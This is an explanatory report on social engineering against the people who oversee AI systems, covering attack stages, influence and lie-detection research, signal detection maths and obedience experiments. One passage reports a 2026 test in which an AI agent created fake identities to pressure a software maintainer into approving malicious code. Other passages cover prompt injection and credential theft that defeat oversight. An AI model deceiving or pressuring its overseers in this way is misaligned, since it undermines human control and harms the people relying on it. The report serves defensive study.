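# Social engineering and manipulation of the people who guard and oversee AI systems

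## What social engineering is and whom it targets around AI systems

Social engineering is a way of getting access, information or an action by influencing a person instead of breaking a technical barrier. For example, an attacker might talk the help desk into issuing a new password instead of guessing an employee's existing one. Callers were already using social engineering on telephone operators in the 1970s and 1980s. It matters for AI systems because people guard them too, by holding the passwords, reviewing the code, approving or refusing what a system does next, and deciding when to stop it. The European AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a threat analysis led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argues that this oversight is itself a new target for attack.

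A gatekeeper is anyone who decides whether a request, change or action goes through. Oversight staff are the people who monitor an AI system, approve or refuse its actions, or can stop it. A help-desk attendant is a gatekeeper but not oversight staff, and attackers often have good reason to start with the help desk.

Official definitions of social engineering vary in breadth. The narrowest in the *social engineering* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. NIST's newer wording adds unauthorised access and fraud. A US federal training requirement, which the compliance site ATO Pathways reproduces, also includes tricking a person into taking an action that harms a system. This broader wording fits AI oversight better, because an attacker can trick a code reviewer into approving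 a malicious change, or a monitor into closing an alert unread, without either of them revealing any information.

*Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (2021), a formal scheme of the field's concepts, lists influence and persuasion alongside deception among the attacker's means, so an attacker does not have to lie. Most attacks still involve a pretext, an invented situation or identity that makes a request look legitimate. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click, log in or send information, and one definition in NIST's *phishing* entry calls it a digital form of social engineering. Voice phishing, or vishing, does the same by phone. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns in *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks* that internet telephony makes a caller's number easy to fake and that people trust the telephone more than they should.

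### Manipulation, persuasion, coercion and bribery

Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they have had trouble saying what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys their attempts. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, often because the target does not notice the influence. This account fits hidden influences well but fits nagging poorly, since nagging is obvious to its target. Others treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or an undeserved feeling of guilt. Still others treat it as pressure, in which the manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, through disapproval, sulking or an awkward scene, but not impossible.

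*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) begins by observing that trickery and pressure each account for only some of the clear cases of manipulation. Gatekeepers face both. A caller who invents an identity is using trickery, while a colleague who complains about a slow reviewer until the reviewer gives in is using pressure and may not have lied. An employee who watches only for lies is unlikely to recognise the complaints as manipulation.

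Honest persuasion gives reasons that the speaker believes and does not hide what the speaker wants. It can be emotional. According to the encyclopedia entry, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines on manipulative AI, as summarized by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, provided that it explains the AI system's objectives and functioning. A worried voice on the telephone is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, because real employees who lose access to their accounts before a deadline are worried too.

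Coercion works through threats or other incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect the target to refuse. No sharp line separates it from manipulation. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted in the encyclopedia entry, placed both on a single spectrum of force that runs from outright compulsion to simple requests. A manager's hint about a bad performance review falls somewhere in the middle.

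Bribery differs from social engineering because the person who takes the money knows what they are doing. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists social engineering among the ways to compromise login credentials, and puts bribes and extortion in a separate category, human intelligence. Ditz and colleagues tie the distinction to what an effective overseer needs: an understanding of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. In their analysis, bribery corrupts the overseer's intention, while coercion removes their control. Social engineering also removes control, they argue, because an attacker with a stolen login acts under the overseer's name. This account of social engineering seems too narrow, because an overseer who keeps the login but approves an action on false information still controls what they do but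 misunderstands the situation.

The categories also overlap in practice. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists "elicitation" under human intelligence, next to bribery. But drawing a secret out of an employee in conversation requires no payment or threat, and by most definitions it is social engineering.

### The stages of an attack

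Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who later trained companies in security, described an attack in four phases: research, building rapport and trust, exploiting that trust, and using what the attacker gains. Mouton, Malan and colleagues found this too imprecise in *Social Engineering Attack Framework* (2014). Their version starts earlier, with the choice of a goal and a target, and adds a separate phase for how the attacker leaves the target.

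Suppose an attacker wants an AI company's source code. The help desk does not have the code, but it can reset the login of an engineer who does, so the attacker targets the help desk. The attacker then reads company pages, social networks and blogs until they have enough material to support a pretext. Mouton and colleagues stress this research because a target is more likely to trust someone who is well informed.

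The attacker then contacts the attendant, in this case by telephone, posing as the engineer and claiming to have lost access to the account. To make the attendant willing to help, the caller may build trust by seeming to know what only a colleague would know, or apply pressure by making any delay look like the attendant's fault. The request is small, and attendants reset logins every day, so this call looks to the attendant like any other.

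The exit is an easily overlooked step that, according to Mouton and colleagues, is meant to return the target to a normal state of mind so that they don't dwell on what happened. This delays the company's response, because an attendant who feels helpful has no reason to report the call. If the login doesn't reach the code, the attacker goes back to research and tries another employee. CISA warns that information from one source in an organisation adds to the attacker's credibility with the next. Once the attacker has a working login and no longer needs to influence a person, the rest is ordinary hacking and falls outside the 2014 framework's definition of social engineering.

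Many attacks skip a phase. *Security in IS and social engineering* (2024), an overview in French, notes that building trust and exploiting it can merge into one phase, and that the last phase may not happen. A mass phishing email, for example, usually has no closing phase. The overview also says that attackers can use AI in every phase, which puts such attacks within reach of many more people.

The attendant sees very little of this. The attacker did the research before phoning and will steal the code somewhere else, so the attendant's only chance to resist is during one short conversation about a routine reset.

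### The gatekeepers around an AI system

A company that builds or runs AI systems has many people in the attendant's position, and their decisions open different things.

| Gatekeeper | What a yes can grant |
|---|---|
| Help-desk staff | Credentials: new passwords, reset logins |
| Engineers | Model weights (the learned parameters of a trained model), code, technical know-how |
| Code reviewers | A merge, meaning that a proposed change enters the shared code |
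| Users and operators of AI agents | Permission for the agent's next action, in answer to an approval prompt |
| Monitors who read alerts | Continued operation, when they dismiss a warning |
| Outside evaluators | Use of their test access, and a favourable finding on safety |
| Managers who decide on release | Release of a model, and instructions that oversight staff will follow |

Engineers can give away secrets without approving anything. A company can keep model weights on secured servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the techniques behind a model also exist in documents, messages and people's heads, and that some can be explained in a brief conversation. Monitors usually approve an action by not objecting, so someone trying to get past them only has to give them a reason to do nothing.

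Outside evaluators can also be targets, because some of them have access that no customer has. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can switch off the developers' misuse filters to measure what a model can do, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains.

An attacker can also use one gatekeeper to reach another. If the help desk resets a monitor's login for the wrong person, that person gains the monitor's powers, and the system will record the intruder's actions as the monitor's own. Ditz and colleagues map who sends what to oversight staff. Users send reports, the AI system sends operating data, support software sends advice on what to decide, managers send instructions, and an outside advisory board sends guidelines. The map was made to find security weaknesses in general, but a pretext could arrive through any of these channels. A forged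 instruction from a manager is a particular concern, because obeying managers is part of the job.

### Outsiders, colleagues and the AI system itself

An outsider has no standing in the organisation and has to invent some. This need not take much money or skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a scale of attackers that runs from one person with a few days and up to $1,000, to a state operation with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. The experts they consulted judged social engineering feasible even at the bottom of the scale because, according to their report, such attacks succeed mainly through human and process failures on the defender's side.

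A colleague already has standing, uses a real name, asks questions that sound normal, and knows which checks people skip on a busy day. The RAND scale puts insiders in the same grade as professional criminal groups because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. A colleague may also apply pressure without meaning harm. A product lead who, before a launch, presses a reviewer to approve a change without checking it is applying the same kind of pressure as an attacker would, with the same result if the reviewer gives in.

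The AI system itself is the newest manipulator on the list. It does not have to find its gatekeeper or invent an excuse for contact, because AI agents are designed to ask for permission and explain what they are doing. The possibility was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when an agent in a test at AISI created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused. We can leave open whether such a system intends to deceive as a person does. According to DLA Piper's summary, the European guidelines do not require that a human intend to deceive, only that the AI system deploys manipulative techniques. Ditz and colleagues also consider an agent that steals an overseer's credentials through badly secured software connections, which would defeat oversight just as thoroughly but without influencing a person.

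These roles overlap. Outsiders often pose as colleagues, and an outsider who plants hidden instructions in material that an AI system reads may be able to turn the system against the people who supervise it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of influence explain why a request might be hard to refuse and suggest where to look for weak points, but they do not show how often people comply. To measure that, researchers run experiments in which they change one feature of a request, hold the rest constant and count how many people comply. This is the best way to establish whether that feature causes compliance. However, the stakes are usually low and the participants are rarely security staff, so laboratory compliance rates are poor predictors of how often help desk staff would comply.

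Training trials are closer to real working conditions. An organisation sends its employees harmless test messages, trains some of them, and compares how the groups respond to later messages. Clicks are easy to count, but they are only a rough proxy for the judgement a code reviewer or monitor needs. Monitoring studies measure this judgement more directly by counting misses (hostile items that a watcher lets through) and false alarms (honest items that the watcher challenges). They can show how attention changes when threats are rare or when an automated system is nearly always right, but most of them don't include attempts to persuade the watcher.

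Case reports prove that something can happen outside a laboratory, but they are a bad guide to how often it happens. RAND stressed in 2024 that publicly known attacks are only a subset of the real ones, and many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The published accounts are also incomplete. Mouton, Leenen and Venter (2016) found in *Social Engineering Attack Examples, Templates and Scenarios* that news articles usually leave out how the attacker chose and researched the target and how the attacker kept the victim calm at the end, so researchers have to infer these steps. A single case supports even less. AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely its agent's behaviour would be under other conditions.

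Expert judgement fills some of the gaps. For the 2026 RAND report, 20 specialists in a workshop, half in person and half remote, gave yes-or-no ratings of how feasible each attack was, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale. These scores reflect informed opinion and deserve more weight where the experts agree. In the 2024 study, experts agreed fairly well about digital attacks, which RAND defines to include social engineering, and much less about human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. They may have agreed partly because they had read the same published cases.

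## Theories of why people with access say yes

Researchers give two main explanations for why a help-desk attendant might reset a login for a stranger. Some list the features that make a request hard to refuse, such as apparent authority or a tight deadline. Others argue that the attendant needs little persuading, because people believe what they hear unless something makes them doubt it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, adds a way to calculate how suspicious the attendant should be and how much that depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes.

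### Cialdini's principles of influence

The best-known list of reasons people say yes comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence: Science and Practice* first appeared in 1985. Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding Scam Victims*, credit his undercover field research with revealing how closely salespeople's methods resemble those of fraudsters. The list originally had six principles, and Cialdini later added a seventh, unity.

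| Principle | Why people agree | Instance at work |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | They obey those who seem entitled to give orders | A reviewer approves a change because a director appears to want it |
| Social proof | They copy what others do | An engineer shares a file after hearing that the rest of the team already has |
| Scarcity | They want what is about to run out | A manager skips a check because a test slot closes within the hour |
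| Commitment and consistency | They stick to what they have already said or done | A monitor who has dismissed several similar alerts dismisses the next one |
| Reciprocation | They return favours | An evaluator shares a result with someone who earlier solved a technical problem for them |
| Liking | They help people they like | An attendant waives a security question for a friendly caller |
| Unity | They favour members of their own group | An engineer answers questions from a stranger who used to work for the same company |

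Under Cialdini's account, adding any one of these features to a request should make people more likely to agree, other things being equal. Psychologists have tested this most famously for authority. The habit of agreeing to such requests is hard to unlearn because it is usually sound. A request that appears to come from a director usually does, and a colleague who helped last week deserves help in return.

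### Principles drawn from real scams

Wilson, a conjuror and expert on cheating, carried out hundreds of scams with two colleagues for the BBC television series *The Real Hustle*. Hidden cameras filmed the unsuspecting victims, who then got their money back. Wilson and Stajano, a computer security researcher, analyzed dozens of these scams and identified seven principles: distraction, social compliance, herd, dishonesty, kindness, need and greed, and time.

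The social compliance principle matches Cialdini's authority, and the herd principle matches his social proof. In one scam based on social compliance, a woman tries to buy an expensive necklace, and two accomplices posing as plainclothes police arrest her for paying with counterfeit cash. They take the necklace away as evidence, and the jeweller thanks them. The hacker Mitnick also used authority against a law enforcement agency, posing as a policeman who knew the jargon, the procedures and the phone numbers. He concluded that the police and the military are easier targets than they look because they have a strong respect for rank. An AI company that tightens security by adding ranks and orders could therefore make some attacks easier.

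The time principle, which resembles scarcity but is more specific, is that people in a hurry switch to rules of thumb and stop reasoning through the request. Armies prepare for this with fixed procedures for challenging strangers at a checkpoint, which restore some of that reasoning. Kindness covers people who help without having received anything first, which reciprocation does not explain. Stajano and Wilson note that many attacks on computer systems rely on this kindness.

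The other principles have no close equivalent in Cialdini's list. Distraction means people absorbed in what they want to do overlook the safeguards meant to protect them. Need and greed means a fraudster who knows what someone wants can use it against them. Dishonesty helps explain why victims keep quiet. An employee who infects the company network while looking for pornography has a strong reason not to help investigators, so Stajano and Wilson suggest that companies consider promising discretion and immunity to victims who cooperate.

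Both lists describe past frauds well, but too easily. Stajano and Wilson use the "419" scam, in which a supposed Nigerian official offers a share of a fortune in return for advance payments, to illustrate four of their seven principles (distraction, dishonesty, need and greed, and time). If one scam fits that many, it is hard to think of a scam that would fit none. The principles even cover opposite motives, such as kindness in a victim who helps a stranger and dishonesty in one who tries to cheat a stranger. The lists also give no way to predict which principle will prevail when two conflict, as when a well-liked colleague asks for something that a director has forbidden.

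A proper test would rank several lures in advance by the principles they use, send them to comparable groups of employees, and see whether the ranking held. Stajano and Wilson did not attempt one. They acknowledge that their material came from a television show rather than a controlled experiment, and they do not report how often the scams failed. They also say that the particular principles matter less than recognising that a small set of such patterns exists. Their work is enough for a designer who wants a checklist of weak points, but it doesn't help much in predicting which lure will work on a given person.

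### How well people detect lies

People are bad at recognising lies, which leaves employees vulnerable to all of these techniques. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical study, about 40 participants each judged 16 strangers who spoke for just under a minute, and half of the statements were lies. On average, participants judged 54% of the statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

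In 19 studies, people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, were not clearly better than ordinary participants at judging whether the same statements were lies. Individuals also barely differ in this ability, according to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), so a company is unlikely to solve the problem by hiring attendants who are good at spotting lies.

One reason for these results is that liars show few signs of lying. *I Told You So!* cites a review of 158 possible signs, which found that nearly 75% were unrelated to deception. Another reason is that people who badly want to be believed tend to look dishonest whether or not they are lying, as Bond and DePaulo found. A real engineer desperate to get back into an account may look more suspicious on a video call than a practised impostor does. The effect disappeared when participants could only hear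 the speaker, but accuracy was still only about 53%, so this doesn't help a telephone attendant much.

These experiments leave out most of what a gatekeeper could use. The participants had to decide on the spot, could not check anything, and knew nothing about the speaker's motives. Outside the laboratory, people who remember discovering a lie rarely say the liar's behaviour gave it away at the time. According to research that Bond and DePaulo cite, the discovery usually took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or other people. The 54% figure is therefore a fair estimate of how well an attendant could judge a stranger by listening, but not of how well the attendant could do with a staff directory and time to make a call.

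### Truth-default theory

In another respect, the 54% figure may be too high. Experimenters tell participants to look for lies, but nobody tells an attendant to do that on a routine call. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that without such prompting people often don't consider that someone might be lying, and they detect almost no lies. This is the core of truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed over several decades. His favourite example is psychology experiments in which a research assistant pretends to be another participant and the real participants almost never suspect it.

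Levine at first attributed this trust to lazy thinking, but came to see it as useful because most people are honest most of the time, and communication would break down if everyone checked everything. An attendant who believes every caller will nearly always be right, but will let in every attacker who calls.

Truth-default theory and the lists of principles differ on which requests are dangerous. On Cialdini's account, an attacker gains by adding authority, scarcity or another form of influence. If Levine is right, a routine request may need none of these, and heavy pressure could backfire by making the employee suspicious. Both accounts could hold for different requests, with influence mattering most when employees know that saying yes would break a rule, and the truth default mattering most when they notice nothing unusual.

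Telling staff to be more suspicious is a weak remedy. Levine reports that suspicious people catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, so on average they are no more accurate. Stel and colleagues found that distrust made people worse at judging both lies and truths. Levine doubts this result because the distrustful participants rated liars as much more honest than truth-tellers, whereas in hundreds of other results people did slightly better than chance.

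Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, thinks people detect lies much better when they attend to what someone says instead of how they say it. Levine advises interviewers to ignore a speaker's manner, learn about the situation beforehand, ask questions whose answers they can check, and then check them. A caller's confidence is poor evidence of honesty, so the attendant would do better to check the story with the manager the caller claims to be travelling with.

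Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a different explanation for the same trust, called the adaptive lie detector account. On this view, people use reliable information when they have it and otherwise make an educated guess based on the fact that most people are honest. Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, conclude that the two theories propose very different mental processes but agree on many predictions about behaviour, so experiments that confirm one will often confirm the other. The difference still matters in practice, because if attendants are making educated guesses, telling them how many hostile calls arrive should change those guesses. If the thought of deception never arises, the statistic will do little unless something in the procedure prompts them to consider deception during the call.

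The theory may also apply to trust in machines. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) extends it to AI and fact-checking, beginning with students who used references that an AI system had made up. An overseer who reads an agent's explanation of its next action might also start by believing it, although an essay alone can't establish this.

### Signal detection theory

An employee may let an attacker through because they couldn't tell the request from an honest one, or because they had doubts but not enough to act on. Signal detection theory separates these two reasons. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains the theory with everyday decisions, such as whether to cycle to work under a grey sky, and the same reasoning applies to a help desk.

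Suppose we can place every request on a single scale by how suspicious it seems to the attendant. Hostile requests score higher on average than honest ones, but the scores overlap because some honest callers forget their employee number and some attackers know one. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, hostile and honest requests look the same, and as d′ grows, their scores overlap less. In the lie-detection experiments that Bond and DePaulo combined, the average d′ was only 0.24.

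The attendant also has a threshold, the level of suspicion at which they challenge a request. Lowering it reduces misses (attacks let through) but causes more false alarms (honest requests challenged). Only a higher d′, meaning a better ability to tell attacks from honest requests, can reduce both. Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. They concluded that the studies differed mainly in where people set their threshold and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

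Where the threshold should be depends on how rare attacks are and what each mistake costs. Let p be the share of requests that are hostile. The likelihood ratio of a request is the number of times more probable its features would be if it were hostile than if it were honest. The expected cost of letting the request through is proportional to p × the likelihood ratio × the cost of a miss. The expected cost of challenging it is proportional, on the same scale, to (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, the attendant should challenge the request whenever its likelihood ratio is higher than

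β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Rare attacks raise β, which means that the attendant should want stronger evidence before challenging anyone. Expensive misses lower it.

### A worked example

Suppose an attendant has a d′ of 2, far better than the people in the lie-detection experiments, and one request in 1,000 is hostile. A false alarm wastes five minutes on a call, and a miss does 1,000 times as much harm, equivalent to losing about two weeks of one person's work. Then β is 999 × 1/1,000, or about 1. If the scores for both kinds of request follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold is halfway between the two averages. The attendant will then challenge about 84% of attacks and 16% of honest requests. In a million requests, the attendant will challenge about 840 attackers and 158,500 honest callers, so only about one challenge in 190 will catch an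 attacker.

This is the best policy available at that level of skill, but it would not feel that way to the attendant, who would spend much of the day questioning honest colleagues and could go weeks without a success.

Now suppose that, for the attendant personally, a miss feels only 10 times worse than a false alarm. This is plausible because a false alarm immediately brings an irritated colleague and a longer queue, while the company may never trace a breach back to one call. β rises to about 100, and the attendant, with the same skill, challenges only about 10% of attacks and about one in 2,000 honest callers. By the company's own weighting, the total harm from mistakes nearly triples, and is only about 10% lower than if the attendant never challenged anyone.

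It would be hard to make up the difference with training alone. If training raised the attendant's d′ from 2 to 3, a large improvement, the share of attacks challenged would rise from 10% to about 49%. Reaching 84% without changing the incentives would take a d′ of about 4.2, so incentives can matter as much as skill.

A company can change these incentives by making misses more painful for its staff or by making challenges less painful. β falls by the same amount whether misses become a hundred times more painful or challenges a hundred times less. But harsher punishment for misses also gives employees a reason to hide them, so making challenges easier looks like the better option. Stajano and Wilson make the related point that an organisation has to let its users question orders if it expects them to do so, and should not hold them liable for obeying a fraudster if it expects obedience.

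The answer changes again when a mistake could be disastrous, as with the theft of a valuable model. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, an attendant using the best threshold will challenge about 90% of honest requests. The company may as well then check everyone, which requires less judgement and gives nobody a reason to feel singled out.

### How closely people follow the calculation

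People do not set their thresholds this precisely. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) report in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* that people move their threshold too little when the two possible answers carry different rewards. They come closer to the best threshold when one kind of item becomes more common than the other, though they often still fall short. A gatekeeper who behaved this way would adjust more fully to how rare attacks are than to how harmful they are, and so would miss too many.

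The economist Kaivanto reached a similar conclusion by applying signal detection theory to spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a chosen person. In Kaivanto's model, employees lean towards missing attacks even without any difference between their own costs and the organisation's. There is also some evidence from real people. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* describes two online experiments that asked participants whether emails were phishing and what they would do with them. Those who expected worse consequences from their actions were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, as the theory predicts, and more confident participants were more willing. These are correlations, so they do not establish that changing the consequences would change anyone's willingness. Participants also performed differently when judging an email and when deciding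 what to do with it, so a test that only asks employees to spot phishing may not predict well how they would respond.

*Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* starts from evidence that people vary widely in their vulnerability to phishing. Yet people barely differ in their ability to detect lies. Some of the variation in vulnerability may come from different thresholds for suspicion, and some from how well people know what a genuine message from the bank or the IT department looks like. That knowledge is easier to teach than lie detection.

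The worked example simplifies a real help desk in two ways. First, it assumes that the attendant considers the possibility of an attack on every call. If truth-default theory is right, attendants don't consider it on most calls, and neither skill nor incentives will make a difference until something prompts them to. Second, the example treats each hostile request as a separate event, although a rejected attacker can call again. Suppose an attacker tries ten attendants, each with an independent 84% chance of challenging the call and stopping the attack. If the attendants do not compare notes, the attacker has about an 82% chance of getting through at least once. If the first attendant to challenge the caller warns the others in time, that chance falls to about 16%.

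## Experiments that ask people to break a rule

Since the early 1960s, researchers have studied what people do when someone asks them to break a rule. They have asked volunteers to hurt a stranger, nurses to give a patient too much of a drug, and university employees to hand over their office keys or run unknown software. The laboratory studies mostly show how people behave when they can see that a request is wrong. The field studies are closer to what happens at a help desk, where an employee may not notice anything unusual about the request.

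### Milgram's obedience experiment

Stanley Milgram described the most famous of these experiments in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, advertised for men to take part in a study of memory and paid 40 of them $4.50 each. They included postal clerks, high school teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each man drew lots with an accomplice posing as another volunteer, and the draw was rigged so that the participant was always the "teacher" and the accomplice the "learner".

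The teacher saw the learner strapped into a chair in the next room, then sat down at a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to give him a shock one step stronger than the last. The learner received no shocks and followed a schedule of wrong answers. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a grey technician's coat urged him on with up to four standard prods, which began with a polite request to continue and ended with telling him he had no other choice. The experimenter had no way of punishing a refusal, and the teachers knew they could keep the money whatever happened.

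Twenty-six of the 40 participants went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. When Milgram let another 40 participants choose the voltage, their highest shocks averaged 82.5 volts, compared with 368 under orders, which indicates that those under orders did not do it for pleasure (Milgram, 1965, *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*).

Researchers still argue about what the participants believed. Milgram wrote that nearly all of them thought the shocks were real, and they rated the pain of the last few at an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, are less sure. They cite apparent scepticism among many participants, notes in which Milgram suggested that some versions were hard to take seriously, and tape recordings in which the experimenter went well beyond the four prods. If some men continued because they had guessed that nobody was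 getting hurt, the 65% figure overstates how many would harm a stranger on command.

The participants' distress is evidence against widespread disbelief. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered, 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter, and Milgram had to stop one session because a participant's laughter became a violent seizure. But a man who was unsure whether the shocks were real might have been just as tense, so the baseline rate is a rough figure. The differences between versions of the experiment are more useful, although they could also mislead if participants found some versions more believable than others.

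In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment. To spare participants the worst of the stress, he ended each session just after the 150-volt point, where the learner first demands to be released. He chose that point because most of Milgram's participants who went past it had continued to the end. Obedience was only somewhat lower than Milgram had found at the same stage. This level of obedience is therefore not peculiar to the early 1960s, but Burger's design cannot show how many people today would continue to 450 volts.

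Milgram ran 23 versions between August 1961 and May 1962, and Haslam and colleagues counted the results from his original records. These versions come closest to a gatekeeper's situation:

| What happened in the session | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The experimenter stayed in the room and the learner protested from next door | 25 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and was available only by telephone | 9 of 40 |
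| The experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
| The experimenter left and put a fellow teacher in charge | 11 of 20 |
| The participant read out the questions and someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

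### Orders by telephone

Most social engineers prefer to telephone rather than appear in person. In Milgram's experiments, however, only about a third as many participants obeyed fully when the experimenter gave orders by telephone as when he gave them in person, according to Milgram's later account, *The Perils of Obedience*. The experimenter could often get a reluctant participant to resume by returning to the room. Researchers at SWPS University in Poland revisited Milgram's results and also concluded that the experimenter's physical closeness increases obedience, as Medical Xpress reported in *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024).

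In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues, a man telephoned nurses on duty at a hospital, introduced himself as a doctor they had never met, and told them to give a patient an unfamiliar drug at a dose well above the maximum printed on the label. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to take such an order by telephone, but nearly all of them set out to give the drug. It was a harmless substitute, and an observer stopped each nurse before it reached a patient.

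The two studies differ in how apparent the harm was to the person taking the order. Milgram's participants could hear a man protesting and believed that the next shock would hurt him. The nurse heard only a doctor giving a routine instruction by telephone, and the only sign of danger was a number on a label. A help-desk attendant is in much the same position as the nurse, because the damage from a wrongly reset login happens later and somewhere else. Milgram's own results suggest that this difference matters, since obedience fell to 16 of 40 participants when the learner sat in the same room and to 12 of 40 when the participant had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate.

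A series of hoax calls in the United States shows how far some people will follow telephone orders outside an experiment. For at least ten years from 1994, a caller posing as a police officer telephoned restaurants and shops, mostly fast-food restaurants in small towns, and told managers that an employee had stolen something. He asked the manager to detain and search the employee, saying no officer was free to come, and then his demands grew worse. More than 70 such calls were reported in 30 states. During the longest call, to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in 2004, the people following the caller's instructions held an 18-year-old employee for three and a half hours, and one of them sexually assaulted her.

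These cases are weak evidence of how often such a call works, because nobody counted the managers who hung up. The caller seems to have tried many places. In February 2004, four Wendy's restaurants in one Massachusetts county received the call on the same night. Even if the great majority of managers refused, a persistent caller would have found dozens who complied. Milgram's telephone result is also limited reassurance for a company, because a caller who succeeds a third as often as a visitor can make far more than three times as many attempts.

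The hoax caller and Milgram's experimenter both began with a mild request and increased it in steps. This looks like Cialdini's commitment principle, since someone who has just given a 300-volt shock, or agreed to a search, has already accepted the reasons for going a little further. But none of Milgram's versions asked for the strongest shock at the start, so his results don't show how much the gradual steps contributed.

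### Colleagues who refuse and authorities who disagree

The strongest protection Milgram found was seeing other people refuse. In the version he reported in 1965, the participant sat at the machine with two fellow teachers, both accomplices. One refused to continue after 150 volts and moved to another part of the room, and the other did the same after 210 volts. The experimenter then told the participant to carry on alone. By this point 25 of the 40 participants had stopped, compared with 8 at the same stage of the baseline version. By the end, 36 had stopped.

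Twenty-seven of those who refused said they would have done so without their colleagues' example. This is hard to reconcile with the baseline, in which only 14 of 40 refused. People are evidently poor judges of how much a colleague's example has just influenced them, so a company that asks its reviewers whether a second reviewer helps may underestimate how much one does.

Encouragement had much less effect than refusal. When the two accomplices urged the participant to obey, 29 of 40 did, barely more than without them. This result may understate the pressure that a sock puppet (a false online identity posing as an independent person who agrees) can add, because these participants already had an experimenter telling them to continue, and a maintainer of public software usually does not. In a version closer to the maintainer's situation, the participant and two accomplices each proposed a voltage,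 and the lowest proposal counted. The accomplices always proposed an increase, but the participant could keep the voltage down alone. Even so, 7 of 40 let it rise to the maximum, compared with 1 of 40 who chose that level when deciding alone. The numbers are small, but they suggest that agreement among peers can have some influence on people even when nobody is giving orders.

People also obeyed less when the experimenters disagreed. In one version, one experimenter told the participant to stop while another told him to continue. Milgram wrote that nobody gave a shock past the point where the experimenters disagreed, but Haslam and colleagues count 4 of 20 participants as fully obedient. The counts probably differ because this version had two parts. The first ended at 150 volts, so Haslam and colleagues used the second, in which participants could go further. On either count, most people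 stopped when an experimenter of equal rank contradicted the order to continue. A security lead who says plainly that the check still applies might similarly help a code reviewer under pressure from a product lead.

Rank and Jacobson's 1977 replication of the hospital study points in the same direction. A doctor again ordered an overdose by telephone, but this time the nurses knew the drug well and could talk to colleagues as usual. Most did not go through with the order. Nurses who know a drug can recognise a dangerous dose, and they can ask someone if they are unsure. Because both conditions changed at once, the study cannot show which mattered more. This may make little practical difference to a company, which can teach its attendants what a normal request looks like and also give them someone to ask.

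The hoax calls often ended when another person became involved. In Blackfoot, Idaho, a colleague walked in and confronted the caller, who hung up. In Panama City, Florida, another manager came into the office to fetch some keys. In Mount Washington, a cook refused to follow the caller's instructions but did nothing else, and the call continued with someone in his place. It ended only after a maintenance worker also refused and the assistant manager, by then suspicious, phoned her boss. The caller had claimed to have the boss on another line, but the boss had been asleep and had not spoken to any police officer.

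The assistant manager's call to her boss was a second-channel check, which means checking a request through a contact route one already knows. One question was enough to expose the caller's story as false. The cook's refusal kept his own conscience clear, but it didn't expose the pretext, so the caller was free to work on the next person.

### Obedience or a shared cause

Milgram argued that people obey orders because they come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. They still care about behaving well, but they judge themselves by how well they carry out the task and leave responsibility for the result to the person in charge. One participant asked who would be responsible for any harm to the learner. The experimenter said he would be, and the participant continued to 450 volts.

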